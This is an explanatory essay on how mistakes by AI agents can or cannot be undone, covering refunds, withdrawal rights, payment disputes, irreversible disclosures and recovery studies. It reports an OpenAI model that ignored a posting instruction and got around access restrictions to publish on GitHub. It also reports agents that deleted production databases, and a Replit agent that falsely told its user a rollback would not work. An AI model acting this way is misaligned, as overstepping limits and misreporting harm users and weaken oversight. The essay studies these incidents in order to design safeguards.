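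People who receive money by mistake usually have to give it back. In a separate opinion in *In re*, Park (2022) described a narrow exception, "discharge for value", which can protect a creditor who was owed the money. It lets creditors treat a debt as settled once it is paid, without worrying that the money might be reclaimed.

The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York (2021) ruled for the lenders, finding that they had believed in good faith, and with good reason, that Revlon was repaying the loan early. The payments exactly matched what Revlon owed.

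The appeals court reversed this in September 2022 for two reasons. The first was that the lenders should have suspected a mistake, as Dickinson Law's *“Bank Error in Your Favor” Only Works in Monopoly* (2022) describes. So many people thought Revlon was insolvent that its debt was trading at 20 to 30 cents on the dollar, which made early repayment in full very unlikely. The second was that the loan wasn't due yet, while the debt in the earlier New York case on which the lenders relied was already "due and payable", as the Second Circuit's *Citibank v. Brigade* (2022) notes.

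Citibank noticed its mistake within a day but needed almost 25 months to win the case. Prior approval had failed to prevent the mistake because all three people missed it.

If the invented company's agent paid a supplier's invoice twice, the supplier would normally have to return the second payment, because the company didn't owe it. But if the agent paid an overdue invoice that the company had hoped to negotiate down, a supplier with no reason to suspect a mistake might be able to keep the money under a rule like New York's. For small sums, a legal right may be of little use in practice, because the company wouldn't sue a customer to recover the extra €30 its agent refunded for the lamp.

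### Returning a purchase without giving a reason

Consumers in the European Union have a simpler remedy. They can usually withdraw from an online purchase within 14 days (counted from delivery, for goods) without giving a reason, so it doesn't matter whether the buyer or the agent entered 100. The shop refunds the price and the standard delivery charge, and the buyer normally pays to send the goods back. Returning 100 boxes of paper could be expensive, but the cost is fairly predictable.

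Since June 19, 2026, traders who sell to EU consumers through a website or app have had to provide an online withdrawal function when the consumer has a right to withdraw from the contract. The consumer selects a clearly labeled option, identifies the contract and confirms the withdrawal, and the trader sends an acknowledgment. The function makes withdrawal easier but doesn't extend the 14-day withdrawal period.

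An unwanted subscription is easier to miss than an unwanted delivery. For services, the 14-day withdrawal period usually starts when the contract is made, so if an agent signs up for a monthly service and the buyer doesn't notice until the second charge, the right will normally have expired. Businesses don't have this right, and for consumers it excludes custom-made goods, food that spoils quickly, and hotel or event bookings for particular dates. An agent that books trips can therefore make many purchases that its user can't withdraw from.

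### Disputing the payment

A buyer can also ask a bank or card company to reverse the payment. These procedures mostly cover unauthorized or incorrectly processed payments. For US debit payments, the customer generally has 60 days after the bank sends the statement to report an error. The bank then has ten business days to investigate, or usually up to 45 calendar days if it provisionally returns the money. US credit card rules also cover goods that never arrived or weren't what the seller agreed to supply, but the 100 boxes arrived and were what the agent ordered.

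Customers may find it difficult to claim that an agent's payment was unauthorized. Under US debit rules, a payment generally doesn't count as unauthorized if the customer gave the card or login details to the person who made it, unless the customer had already told the bank that this person no longer had permission. A bank could argue that the same rule applies when a customer gives those details to an AI agent's provider.

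EU customers have up to 13 months to report unauthorized or incorrectly processed payments. If an agent enters the wrong account number, though, the customer's bank generally only has to make reasonable efforts to recover the money. Direct debits in euros are easier to reverse, because a customer can usually get one refunded within eight weeks without giving a reason. But the refund doesn't cancel the purchase, so the seller can still demand payment.

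Payment companies have begun building systems for purchases by agents. In April 2025, Visa and Mastercard announced programs that give an agent a substitute for the customer's card number, with optional limits on its use. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, announced that September, has the user digitally sign a record of what the agent may buy, which could settle some disputes about the agent's authority. Mondaq's *AI Agents Are Starting to Act Inside the Transaction* warns that a company may know its agent acted sensibly but be unable to prove that the user authorized the specific purchase.

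The value of such a record depends on how precise it is. If the buyer signed an instruction to buy ten boxes for at most $300, the record would be strong evidence that the agent exceeded its authority, and software could have blocked the order before payment. If the buyer instead signed an instruction to restock the office for up to $5,000, the record would help the shop show that the buyer had authorized all 100 boxes.

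## Why disclosed information cannot be recalled

If a company's AI agent pays a supplier twice, the supplier can send the extra money back, which leaves the company roughly where it started. If the agent emails one customer's file to another, the second customer can return the file but will still have read it and may have kept a copy.

Copying a file leaves the original unchanged, so the owner may not notice, whereas taking €50 from an account lowers the balance. Copies are easy to make, and no ledger shows who has one. An exchange can cancel a trade because it controls the record of that trade, but nobody controls a record of everyone who knows a customer's diagnosis.

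After a disclosure, people can try to do three different things:

- Delete the copies. This reaches only the copies someone can find, and it doesn't make a reader forget.
- Limit how people use the information, for example through a court order. This restrains only people who are subject to the order and obey it.
- End the information's value, for example by canceling a leaked card number. This works even on copies nobody knows about, but only if the information can be replaced.

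### What "recall" buttons do

Gmail's undo button is a very short form of staging, because Gmail waits before sending the message. Users can choose a delay of 5, 10, 20 or 30 seconds (Google, *Send or unsend Gmail messages*), and the default is five seconds (Levine, 2023, *How to undo send in Gmail for up to 30 seconds*). Gmail can't recall the message once the delay is over (University of Alaska, *Undo Send in Gmail*).

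Outlook can recall messages for work and school accounts by deleting them from recipients' mailboxes. According to Microsoft's *Work with Cloud-based Message Recall*, this works only within one organization and does not delete copies that a recipient has forwarded by hand. If a mailbox is on legal hold, the recalled message still turns up in searches for evidence.

| Service | What the button does | Time limit | What it can't undo |
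|---|---|---|---|
| Gmail | Delays sending | 5 to 30 seconds | Anything already sent |
| Outlook.com, for personal accounts | Delays sending, if the user turns this on | Up to 30 seconds | Anything already sent |
| Outlook, for work and school accounts | Deletes the message from mailboxes in the same organization | Keeps trying for up to 24 hours | Messages to other organizations, and copies forwarded by hand |
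| iMessage | Removes the message from the conversation | 2 minutes after sending | Copies on some devices with older software |
| WhatsApp | Deletes the message for everyone in the chat | Up to two days after sending | Anything the recipient has already read |

Recalling a message can take away the reader's copy but not what the reader learned from it. Microsoft's page for administrators says that Outlook's recall now removes opened messages as well as unopened ones, unless an administrator changes the setting, though its help page for users still gives the older rule that recall works only on unopened messages. Deleting a message can also draw attention to it. Which? notes that WhatsApp shows the contact a line saying that a message was deleted. Apple's *How to unsend messages on your iPhone* warns that people with older software may still see a message after it is unsent.

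None of these buttons would help the invented company much, because most of its 40 daily emails go to customers outside the organization. A person takes about 30 seconds to check an email, so a 30-second delay would help only if someone started reading each email as soon as the agent sent it. An agent that sends mail through a programming interface may not get even that delay, just as PocketOS's agent didn't get the 48 hours that Railway's dashboard allowed.

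### Information that can be replaced

If a password or key leaks, the owner can revoke it and issue a new one. All copies of the old one then stop working, even copies the owner never finds. Revoking it doesn't undo what someone has already read or changed with it, so the owner still needs to act quickly.

Developers often leak keys by leaving them in code they publish. In 2019, Michael Meli and two colleagues at North Carolina State University reported that by searching GitHub continuously, they could find a newly published key in a median of 20 seconds. They measured how fast a determined searcher could find a key, not how fast thieves do. But a thief can run the same search, and a human reviewer is unlikely to notice the mistake first.

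Owners are much slower to respond. GitGuardian, a company that sells software for finding such leaks, reported in 2025 that 70% of the valid keys it had detected in public code in 2022 still worked. Some owners presumably never learned of the leak. Others may have deleted the key from the file and thought that was enough. Deleting the key doesn't stop it from working, and it usually remains in the version history and in any copies people have made.

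Other kinds of information are harder to replace:

| What leaks | What ends its value | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| A key or password | Revoking it | Anything someone did with it beforehand |
| A card number | A new card | Earlier purchases, which the bank may refund |
| Next month's prices | Their publication next month | Any advantage a competitor gained in the meantime |
| A home address | Moving house | The disruption and cost of the move |
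| A medical diagnosis | Nothing | The reader's knowledge |

Waghmare and Sufi's scheme classes an agent's email as irreversible whether it discloses a key or a diagnosis. If someone notices a leaked key quickly, the company can revoke it and issue a new one with little disruption. A diagnosis can't be replaced, and its disclosure can affect a customer for life. Compensation may help, but an employer or relative who has read the record still knows what it said.

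### The Afghan data leak

On February 22, 2022, an official at the UK Ministry of Defence emailed a spreadsheet to a trusted contact outside the ministry. It listed Afghans who had applied to move to Britain, many of whom had worked with British forces and feared reprisals from the Taliban. The file appeared to cover about 150 applicants but also contained data on more than 18,500 other applications, according to a parliamentary report quoted in Professional Security's *MPs on Afghan data breach*. The National Audit Office's *The Afghanistan Response Route* (2025) puts the total at 18,700 applicants, and some entries included details of applicants' relatives.

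The ministry discovered the leak on August 14, 2023, almost 18 months later, after someone posted the details of ten applicants on Facebook. It asked Facebook to remove the posts, but it could no longer control who had access to the file itself, as IDM's *Afghan Data Breach Report Exposes Systemic Failures* describes.

The ministry couldn't delete the copies, so it tried to keep people from looking for them. On September 1, 2023, the High Court granted a "super-injunction", which banned reporting of both the leak and the order. The court accepted the ministry's assessment that the Taliban would very probably obtain the data if the leak became widely known. It lifted the order on July 15, 2025.

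The secrecy also kept many people on the list from learning that they might be in danger. In August 2023 the government tried to warn applicants in Pakistan, but the ministry did not contact others, partly because each warning could spread the news. It waited until just before the public announcement in July 2025 to notify everyone it could reach. The Defence Committee's *Afghan allies left in danger by years of delay* accepts that a short period of secrecy may have been justified, but criticizes how long the injunction lasted and the harm it did to public scrutiny and trust.

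Meanwhile, the government secretly began moving the people it thought were in the most danger to Britain. As of July 2025, the National Audit Office reported these figures:

| Consequence of the leak | Number or cost |
|---|---|
| Applicants offered resettlement because of the leak | 1,531 |
| Their family members, partly estimated | 5,824 |
| Total eligible for resettlement because of the leak | 7,355 |
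| Resettlement, past and future | About £850 million |
| Legal costs | At least £2.5 million |
| Compensation | Unknown |

The £850 million is the ministry's estimate, and the auditors said they hadn't received enough evidence to be confident in it. The ministry also estimated the cost at £128,000 per resettled person, which would come to about £940 million for all 7,355. It couldn't say exactly what it had spent because it hadn't recorded the scheme's costs separately. It said it had to avoid doing so to comply with the super-injunction.

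Resettling a person whose name has leaked is roughly like revoking a leaked key. The list may still exist, but it is much less useful to the Taliban once the person is in Britain. Revoking a key costs almost nothing, while the ministry's total works out at about £116,000 per person.

The danger may have been smaller than the government feared. Paul Rimmer, who reviewed the policy for the ministry, concluded in June 2025 that merely being on the list was unlikely to make someone a target, and that the data might not have spread as far as people first assumed. He described the resettlement scheme as an extremely significant response to what was probably a limited extra risk. But in 2023 the government didn't know who had copies of the file, so it had to plan and pay for the possibility that the Taliban did.

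Prior approval might not have stopped this email. An approver who opened the spreadsheet and saw 150 rows going to a trusted contact could easily have agreed. According to the parliamentary report, checking an Excel file for hidden data is fairly simple. When the invented company's agent attaches a file to an email, software should count every row, including hidden ones, before the email is sent.

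### A public post that others built on

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a case in which an AI model made the disclosure. During an internal test, the model was working on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public benchmark for training a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI had told it to post its results only to Slack. The model instead followed the benchmark's instructions, which ask for results as a pull request on GitHub. It spent an hour finding a way around the restrictions meant to block outside access.

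OpenAI closed the pull request quickly, but other participants had already seen it, and people can normally still read a closed pull request on GitHub. Six later record-setting entries cited it. Claude Opus 4.7, an Anthropic model that another company was testing on the same benchmark, produced one of the six after reading the pull request and adding ideas from it to its own solution.

The post revealed a better way to adjust the learning rate during training, so the harm was probably slight. But OpenAI could no longer choose whether to publish the method, and it could trace the spread only because the other participants gave credit, which people who read a leaked customer file don't usually do.

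A rule requiring approval for public posts wouldn't have been enough here, because the model had already ignored an instruction and bypassed a technical barrier. OpenAI paused access to the model and added monitoring that follows a whole session and can interrupt it. To prevent a disclosure, such monitoring has to interrupt the session before the post appears, because even ten minutes later other people would already have known the information.

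### What the law can restrict

Courts can sometimes stop people from using disclosed information, but they can't make them forget it. Suppose a company's AI agent collects documents for a US federal lawsuit and accidentally includes a letter from the company's lawyers. Such letters are normally privileged, meaning the other side can't demand them or use them as evidence. Under Federal Rule of Evidence 502(b), the company keeps the privilege if the disclosure was accidental, the company had taken reasonable steps to prevent it, and it promptly took reasonable steps to correct it.

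Once the company gives notice, a companion rule of civil procedure requires the other side to return, set aside or destroy the letter. The other side can't use it until the court has settled any dispute over privilege, and must try to retrieve any copies it has passed on. But its lawyers may already have read that the company considers its case weak, and they can bargain accordingly. A company that let its agent send such documents unchecked might also struggle to show that it took reasonable steps to prevent the mistake. Rule 502(d) offers better protection, because the court can order in advance that disclosures in the case won't waive the privilege. But that order only covers privilege in legal proceedings, and a competitor that has read a document will still know what it says.

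The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) deals more directly with copies. Article 17 lets people demand that an organization erase their personal data in certain situations, such as when the organization no longer needs the data or processed it unlawfully. Exceptions include data needed for a legal claim. If the organization has made the data public, it must also take reasonable steps to tell others processing the data that the person wants links and copies erased. Article 19 requires it to notify everyone it gave the data to of the erasure, unless this is impossible or would take disproportionate effort.

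These duties work well when the invented company has shared a customer's address with a courier, because it has logged who received the address and the courier must also follow the GDPR. They work badly when the company has emailed a file to the wrong customer, since the GDPR generally doesn't cover private individuals acting for purely personal purposes. If that customer passes the file on without the company's knowledge, the company can't notify the people who receive it.

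An injunction against publishing information may lose its purpose once the information is out. In 1988 the House of Lords refused to permanently ban British newspapers from reporting on *Spycatcher*, the memoirs of a former intelligence officer, because the book was already on sale abroad. In *PJS v News Group Newspapers* in 2016, however, the UK Supreme Court kept an injunction protecting a celebrity's private life, even though foreign media had named him and his name was widely available online. The judges reasoned that coverage in the English press would intrude further on him and his children.

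The difference lies mostly in how the information does harm. A ban on further publication is worthwhile when each new story adds to the harm, as with gossip about a family. It comes too late when the harm is complete once the wrong person knows, as with a trade secret in a competitor's hands, though a court may still restrict how the competitor uses the secret. A third weakness of the Afghan order was that it could restrain British journalists but not the Taliban.

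### Data that has reached a trained model

Leaked text may also end up in an AI model's training data. Deleting it from the training files doesn't change a model already trained on them, because the information is spread across the model's numerical settings. Developers can retrain the model without the text, but this is expensive for a large model. "Unlearning" methods adjust the existing model instead, but how much they remove is uncertain. In a paper presented at a machine-learning conference in 2025, Zhiwei Zhang and colleagues tested several such methods that also try to preserve the model's other abilities. On average, the models retained 21% of the information that was meant to be removed. This rose to 83% after a common form of compression that stores the model's settings less precisely, apparently because much of the information had been hidden rather than erased. Other methods may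 do better, but a company that has leaked a customer's file shouldn't count on anyone being able to remove it from a model later.

### Which messages can go without approval

Some messages disclose so little that the company loses almost nothing if one goes out by mistake. The invented company could let its agent send an email without approval when all of these are true:

- The recipient is known. The agent is replying to the address the customer wrote from, with nobody copied in.
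- The email contains no private data, including in attachments, links and quoted text.
- The content is already public, such as opening hours or the published returns policy.

A trusted recipient isn't enough without the other two conditions. Waghmare and Sufi's session guard exempts approved destinations, but the Afghan spreadsheet also went to someone the sender trusted. Public content isn't enough either, because sending a customer's employer a public leaflet about debt help reveals that the customer asked for it.

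Software should check these conditions, because an agent that has read a customer's file may include part of it in a friendly sentence. The simplest way is to let the agent choose from fixed texts that staff have approved in advance. Any email the agent writes in its own words would still need a person's approval before being sent.

Suppose 15 of the 40 daily emails can use fixed texts. If one in a thousand of these gives the wrong opening hours and costs the company €5 in goodwill, the expected loss is half a cent per email, while having a person approve an email costs €0.50. A person still has to approve the other 25, which at thirty seconds each takes about twelve and a half minutes a day. The company could use the seven and a half minutes it saves to read those 25 more carefully.

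## What remains after a reversal

Disclosure is one way a mistake can outlast its reversal. Trofimov and Novikov describe three others:

- Residue is a part of the canceled task that survives. When the agent cancels the trip that broke its €1,500 budget, the company still holds the €900 non-refundable flight.
- Contamination occurs when an action that stands depends on one the agent has withdrawn. The invitations still name a room whose booking no longer exists.
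- Phantom compensation occurs when an outsider acts on something before the agent takes it back. A supplier starts work on an offer, the agent withdraws the offer, and the supplier's work stands.

Buying the non-refundable item last avoids much of the residue, and holding the invitations until the room booking is final prevents the contamination.

A supplier's losses are harder to deal with. Suppose the invented company's agent mistakenly orders 500 custom lampshades and cancels two hours later, by which time the supplier has cut €2,000 of fabric. The company can cancel the order because its own software placed it, but the supplier cut the fabric. The cutting doesn't appear in the company's log, and the supplier may have no duty to report it. The company could pay the €2,000, but that would only shift the loss to itself. To prevent the loss, the company has to hold back the order until it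 is sure the order is correct.

An outbox gives the company control over a message only until the message goes out. None of the six agent systems that Trofimov and Novikov compared controls how outsiders react after that.

### How the chance of a clean reversal falls

The longer a mistake stands, the more likely an outsider is to act on it. Suppose, for illustration, that outsiders act on a changed customer record at a constant rate of 0.2 a day, or once every five days on average. The chance that nobody has acted after *t* days is then e^(−0.2*t*). The figures in the last column assume the same average rate, but with outsiders acting on half the records at 0.4 a day and never acting on the other half.

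| Time until reversal | Clean, if all records are alike | Clean, if half are never touched |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 99% | 99% |
| 1 day | 82% | 84% |
| 3.5 days | 50% | 62% |
| 7 days | 25% | 53% |
| 30 days | 0.2% | 50% |

The invented company's 30-day undo window is therefore only the time staff have to write the old value back. They could still restore a record on day 30, but if all records were alike, an outsider would almost certainly have acted on the wrong value by then. Even the cap on unreviewed changes lets a change wait five working days, or a full calendar week, after which only a quarter of reversals would be clean.

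Edited records probably come into use at different rates. A courier may use a new delivery address tomorrow, while a note on a dormant account may go unread forever. Reviewers should therefore start with the records that a courier, bank or customer will use soon. The company could estimate the rates by sampling past edits and checking when a delivery, payment or customer first depended on the new value.

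### Accidents in which agents deleted data

In July 2025, an agent on the coding platform Replit deleted a live database belonging to SaaStr, a community for software founders. In February 2026, Claude Code deleted the production database of DataTalks.Club, an online course platform whose founder, Alexey Grigorev, described the incident in *How I Dropped Our Production Database*. An AI agent also deleted production data at PocketOS, as founder Jer Crane reported in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*. Railway later recovered the database.

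The first three rows below rest mainly on those accounts. The other four come from Adversa AI's *Nine AI coding agent incidents that ended with deleted data*, a second-hand summary by a company that sells software for blocking such commands.

| Case | What the agent did | What came back | Time to recover | What the victim lost anyway |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SaaStr, July 2025 | Deleted 1,206 executive records and at least 1,196 company profiles | The data | Not published | No records, by SaaStr's account |
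| DataTalks.Club, February 2026 | Deleted the live system, its database and its snapshots | The database | About 24 hours | A day of service, and about 10% more on the cloud bill |
| PocketOS, April 2026 | Deleted the live database and its backups | A three-month-old copy, then apparently everything | About three days | A weekend of emergency work |
| A developer's Ubuntu system, October 2025 | Deleted every file the user owned | Nothing | Never | Weeks or months of project work |
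| A photographer's computer, November 2025 | Wiped an entire drive | Nothing | Never | Everything on the drive |
| An AWS billing tool in one Chinese region, December 2025 | Deleted and recreated the live environment | The service | About 13 hours | The service during that time |
| A developer's test project, July 2026 | Emptied every table in a live database | Everything, by the developer's account | Hours | The developer's time |

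Amazon disputes that AI caused the AWS outage and blames a misconfigured role.

Four of Adversa AI's nine cases ended with no recovery, and in all four the agent had destroyed files on the user's own computer. The three full recoveries involved hosted databases or cloud services, as did the DataTalks.Club and PocketOS incidents. In another case, the agent deleted everything on a user's machine, and he recovered only what was on Google Drive and GitHub. The sample is tiny, but the pattern makes sense, because a hosting company often keeps copies that a customer's agent can't reach.

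The customers couldn't count on those copies, though. Grigorev's agent loaded an old file listing the live system, then ran a command meant to remove duplicates. The command also deleted every snapshot he could see. He paid for a higher support tier to get help faster, and AWS support found another snapshot that didn't appear in his account. Abdelwahab writes in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that Railway keeps off-site copies for disasters. Yet more than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway couldn't tell Crane whether recovery was possible. Neither customer could restore the data alone, so both deletions fail Waghmare and Sufi's test for a restorable action, even though both ended well.

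A restored copy can also be out of date. Grigorev's last nightly backup ran at 2 a.m. and the agent deleted the database at about 11 p.m. If AWS restored that backup alone, up to 21 hours of students' submissions would be missing. Grigorev describes the database as fully restored and doesn't mention any missing submissions.

SaaStr's agent told the founder, Jason Lemkin, that a rollback wouldn't work, which nearly kept him from recovering the deleted data. He recovered it manually, Fortune (2025) reported. A Replit spokesperson quoted in IT Brew's *How reversible is an agentic mistake?* said that saved checkpoints had reversed the deletion and that the agent had hallucinated its claim about the rollback. Replit has since made its agent search the company's documentation before answering such questions. A user should still check with the platform before giving up, since an agent that has just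 made a serious mistake is a poor source on how to fix it.

### Why there is no reliable recovery rate

Two recent studies counted recoveries in public reports. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, examined 290 reports of agents misusing files, of which 207 described confirmed harm or a demonstrated attack. Where they could tell whether recovery was possible, the results were:

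| Outcome | Share |
|---|---|
| Easy to recover | 31% |
| Recoverable with substantial effort | 29% |
| Partly lost | 17% |
| Completely lost | 23% |

Hapuarachchi (2026), in *Exercised, Rarely Recovered*, studied 128 reports from real work in which people used a recovery mechanism such as undo, resuming from a saved point, human approval or logs. The mechanism fully recovered the run in 19 reports, partly recovered it in 54 and failed in 45, while ten were unclear. Rollback and undo fully succeeded in only one of 15 reports. In one of the other reports, the user reverted the main agent's edits, but its helper agents' edits stayed in place.

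The logs worked better, leading to a full recovery in seven of 25 reports and never failing outright, because users could read what had happened and repair it themselves. Hapuarachchi found no report of anyone using a compensating action for an outside effect, and no coding agent that offered one. Research systems such as RAC, which Hapuarachchi helped develop, offer compensating actions, but the evidence for them comes from benchmarks.

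Neither study gives the share of all reversals that succeed. Of Hapuarachchi's 128 reports, 98 rested only on GitHub issues, which people mostly open when something breaks. Suppose users make 1,000 reversals and 990 succeed completely. If users publicly report one in five failures but only one in 1,000 successes, the public record will contain about two failures and one success. About two thirds of the reported reversals will then be failures, even though only 1% of all reversals failed.

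Some failures are never reported. Among Zhong and colleagues' reports where the user's awareness was known, 83% of users noticed the harm at once and 10% noticed later. The rest never noticed, and security researchers reported those cases. Someone who doesn't know a file is missing can't report it, so the true number of unnoticed losses could be much higher.

A larger catalog, *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026), has the same problem. It contains 487 records of agent-related events. Of the 92 that no attacker triggered, 87 caused actual harm. Few people publish a mistake that caused no harm, so this 95% can't be taken as the share of all agent mistakes that are harmful. Among the 336 records where a generative AI agent itself acted, 24% involved actual harm, but the share rises to 40% when the ten most frequent sources are excluded. Kumar and colleagues warn against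 using such figures as failure rates, since nobody knows how many times agents ran without incident.

Accident databases can also omit recoveries. The OECD's *AI Coding Assistant Accidentally Deletes 2.5 Years of Website Data* (2026) says that Grigorev lost the data, but Fortune (2026) reported that he restored it with help from AWS. The OECD's PocketOS entry and the AI Incident Database's *SaaStr* page both list significant data loss, although the owners got their data back. A count of permanent losses based on these entries would therefore be wrong about at least three cases. The entries may rely on early news coverage, which tends to appear before the repair is finished.

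Ordinary coding work looks less alarming. In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) analyzed 20,574 coding sessions and found 16,118 episodes in which a developer visibly objected to what the agent had done. About 90.5% of these episodes took the developer extra effort or reduced their trust, but did no irreversible damage to a system. However, the AI judge that rated severity matched human experts only 64% of the time, and the method misses damage that nobody objected to. The study also doesn't show how many attempts to undo the damage worked.

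Other failure studies measure different things. *What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (2026) found data loss in 31.1% of the incidents it graded, but that figure doesn't show how many users recovered their data. Wang and colleagues examined 95 failed runs, and in 31% of them a deviation was flagged but never removed. Runs that an agent had repaired successfully probably weren't in that sample, because it included only failures.

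There is therefore no good estimate of how often people can completely reverse an agent's mistake. A company can at least measure part of the rate itself. Grigorev now has software create a new database from the latest backup every night and run a simple query on it. After 300 such nights without a failure, a company could be 95% confident that fewer than about 1% of restores fail. The query wouldn't detect wrong values, though, and the test can't show whether outsiders have already acted on a mistake.

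### When undoing a mistake harms someone else

Restoring data can still leave people who had no part in the mistake worse off. PocketOS's agent deleted the database on a Friday afternoon. On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect rental cars from businesses that had no record of their bookings. PocketOS restored a three-month-old backup, which let those businesses work again but left out every customer who had signed up since. Stripe, the payment company, was still billing some of these newer customers for accounts that no longer existed. Crane spent the day helping businesses rebuild bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails.

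Recovering the full database on Monday presumably required another repair, merging the recovered data with any bookings that businesses had rebuilt or taken over the weekend. Some bookings could have been duplicated. Restoring the old backup immediately was probably still right, because the businesses couldn't wait for a recovery that might never come.

Sometimes staff can easily undo a mistake but have good reason to let it stand. Suppose a company's AI agent misreads a policy and promises 200 customers a discount of €4 a month for a year. Staff notice after three months. They could restore the old price in seconds and save 200 × €4 × 9 = €7,200 over the remaining nine months. But if 20 customers left because of the broken promise, and each would have brought in €500 of profit in that time, the company would lose €10,000. It would do better to honor the existing discounts and stop the agent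 from offering new ones.

The answer depends on when staff notice the mistake. If they had caught it before the agent told anyone, they could have saved the full €9,600 at almost no cost. After that, the possible saving falls every month, while more customers may turn down another supplier's offer because of the discount. The company's calculation counts those customers' losses only if they leave or make a claim, but a fair decision would count them either way.

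Courts sometimes protect this kind of reliance. In *Lipkin Gorman v Karpnale* (1991), the House of Lords recognized a defense in English law called change of position. If the invented company mistakenly refunds €500 and the customer, in good faith, spends €300 of it on a trip they wouldn't otherwise have taken, the company may be able to recover only €200. A customer who spends the money on groceries they would have bought anyway normally still owes all €500. A customer who knew the refund was a mistake can't use the defense.

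Reliance is a weaker argument against reversal when the people making it mainly want to keep a windfall. A customer may exaggerate how much they planned around a discount, and honoring 200 mistaken discounts is unfair to customers who pay full price. But a reversal can hurt people who gained nothing from the mistake, which was one reason Ethereum's developers did not reverse the Bybit theft.

The company can make customers less likely to rely on a change by telling them it is provisional. For example, the agent could tell customers that a discount will apply once staff confirm it within two days. Customers would then have less reason to turn down other offers, and staff could withdraw a mistaken discount before many people had planned around it. This works only if staff check within the two days, since customers will reasonably treat silence after that as confirmation.
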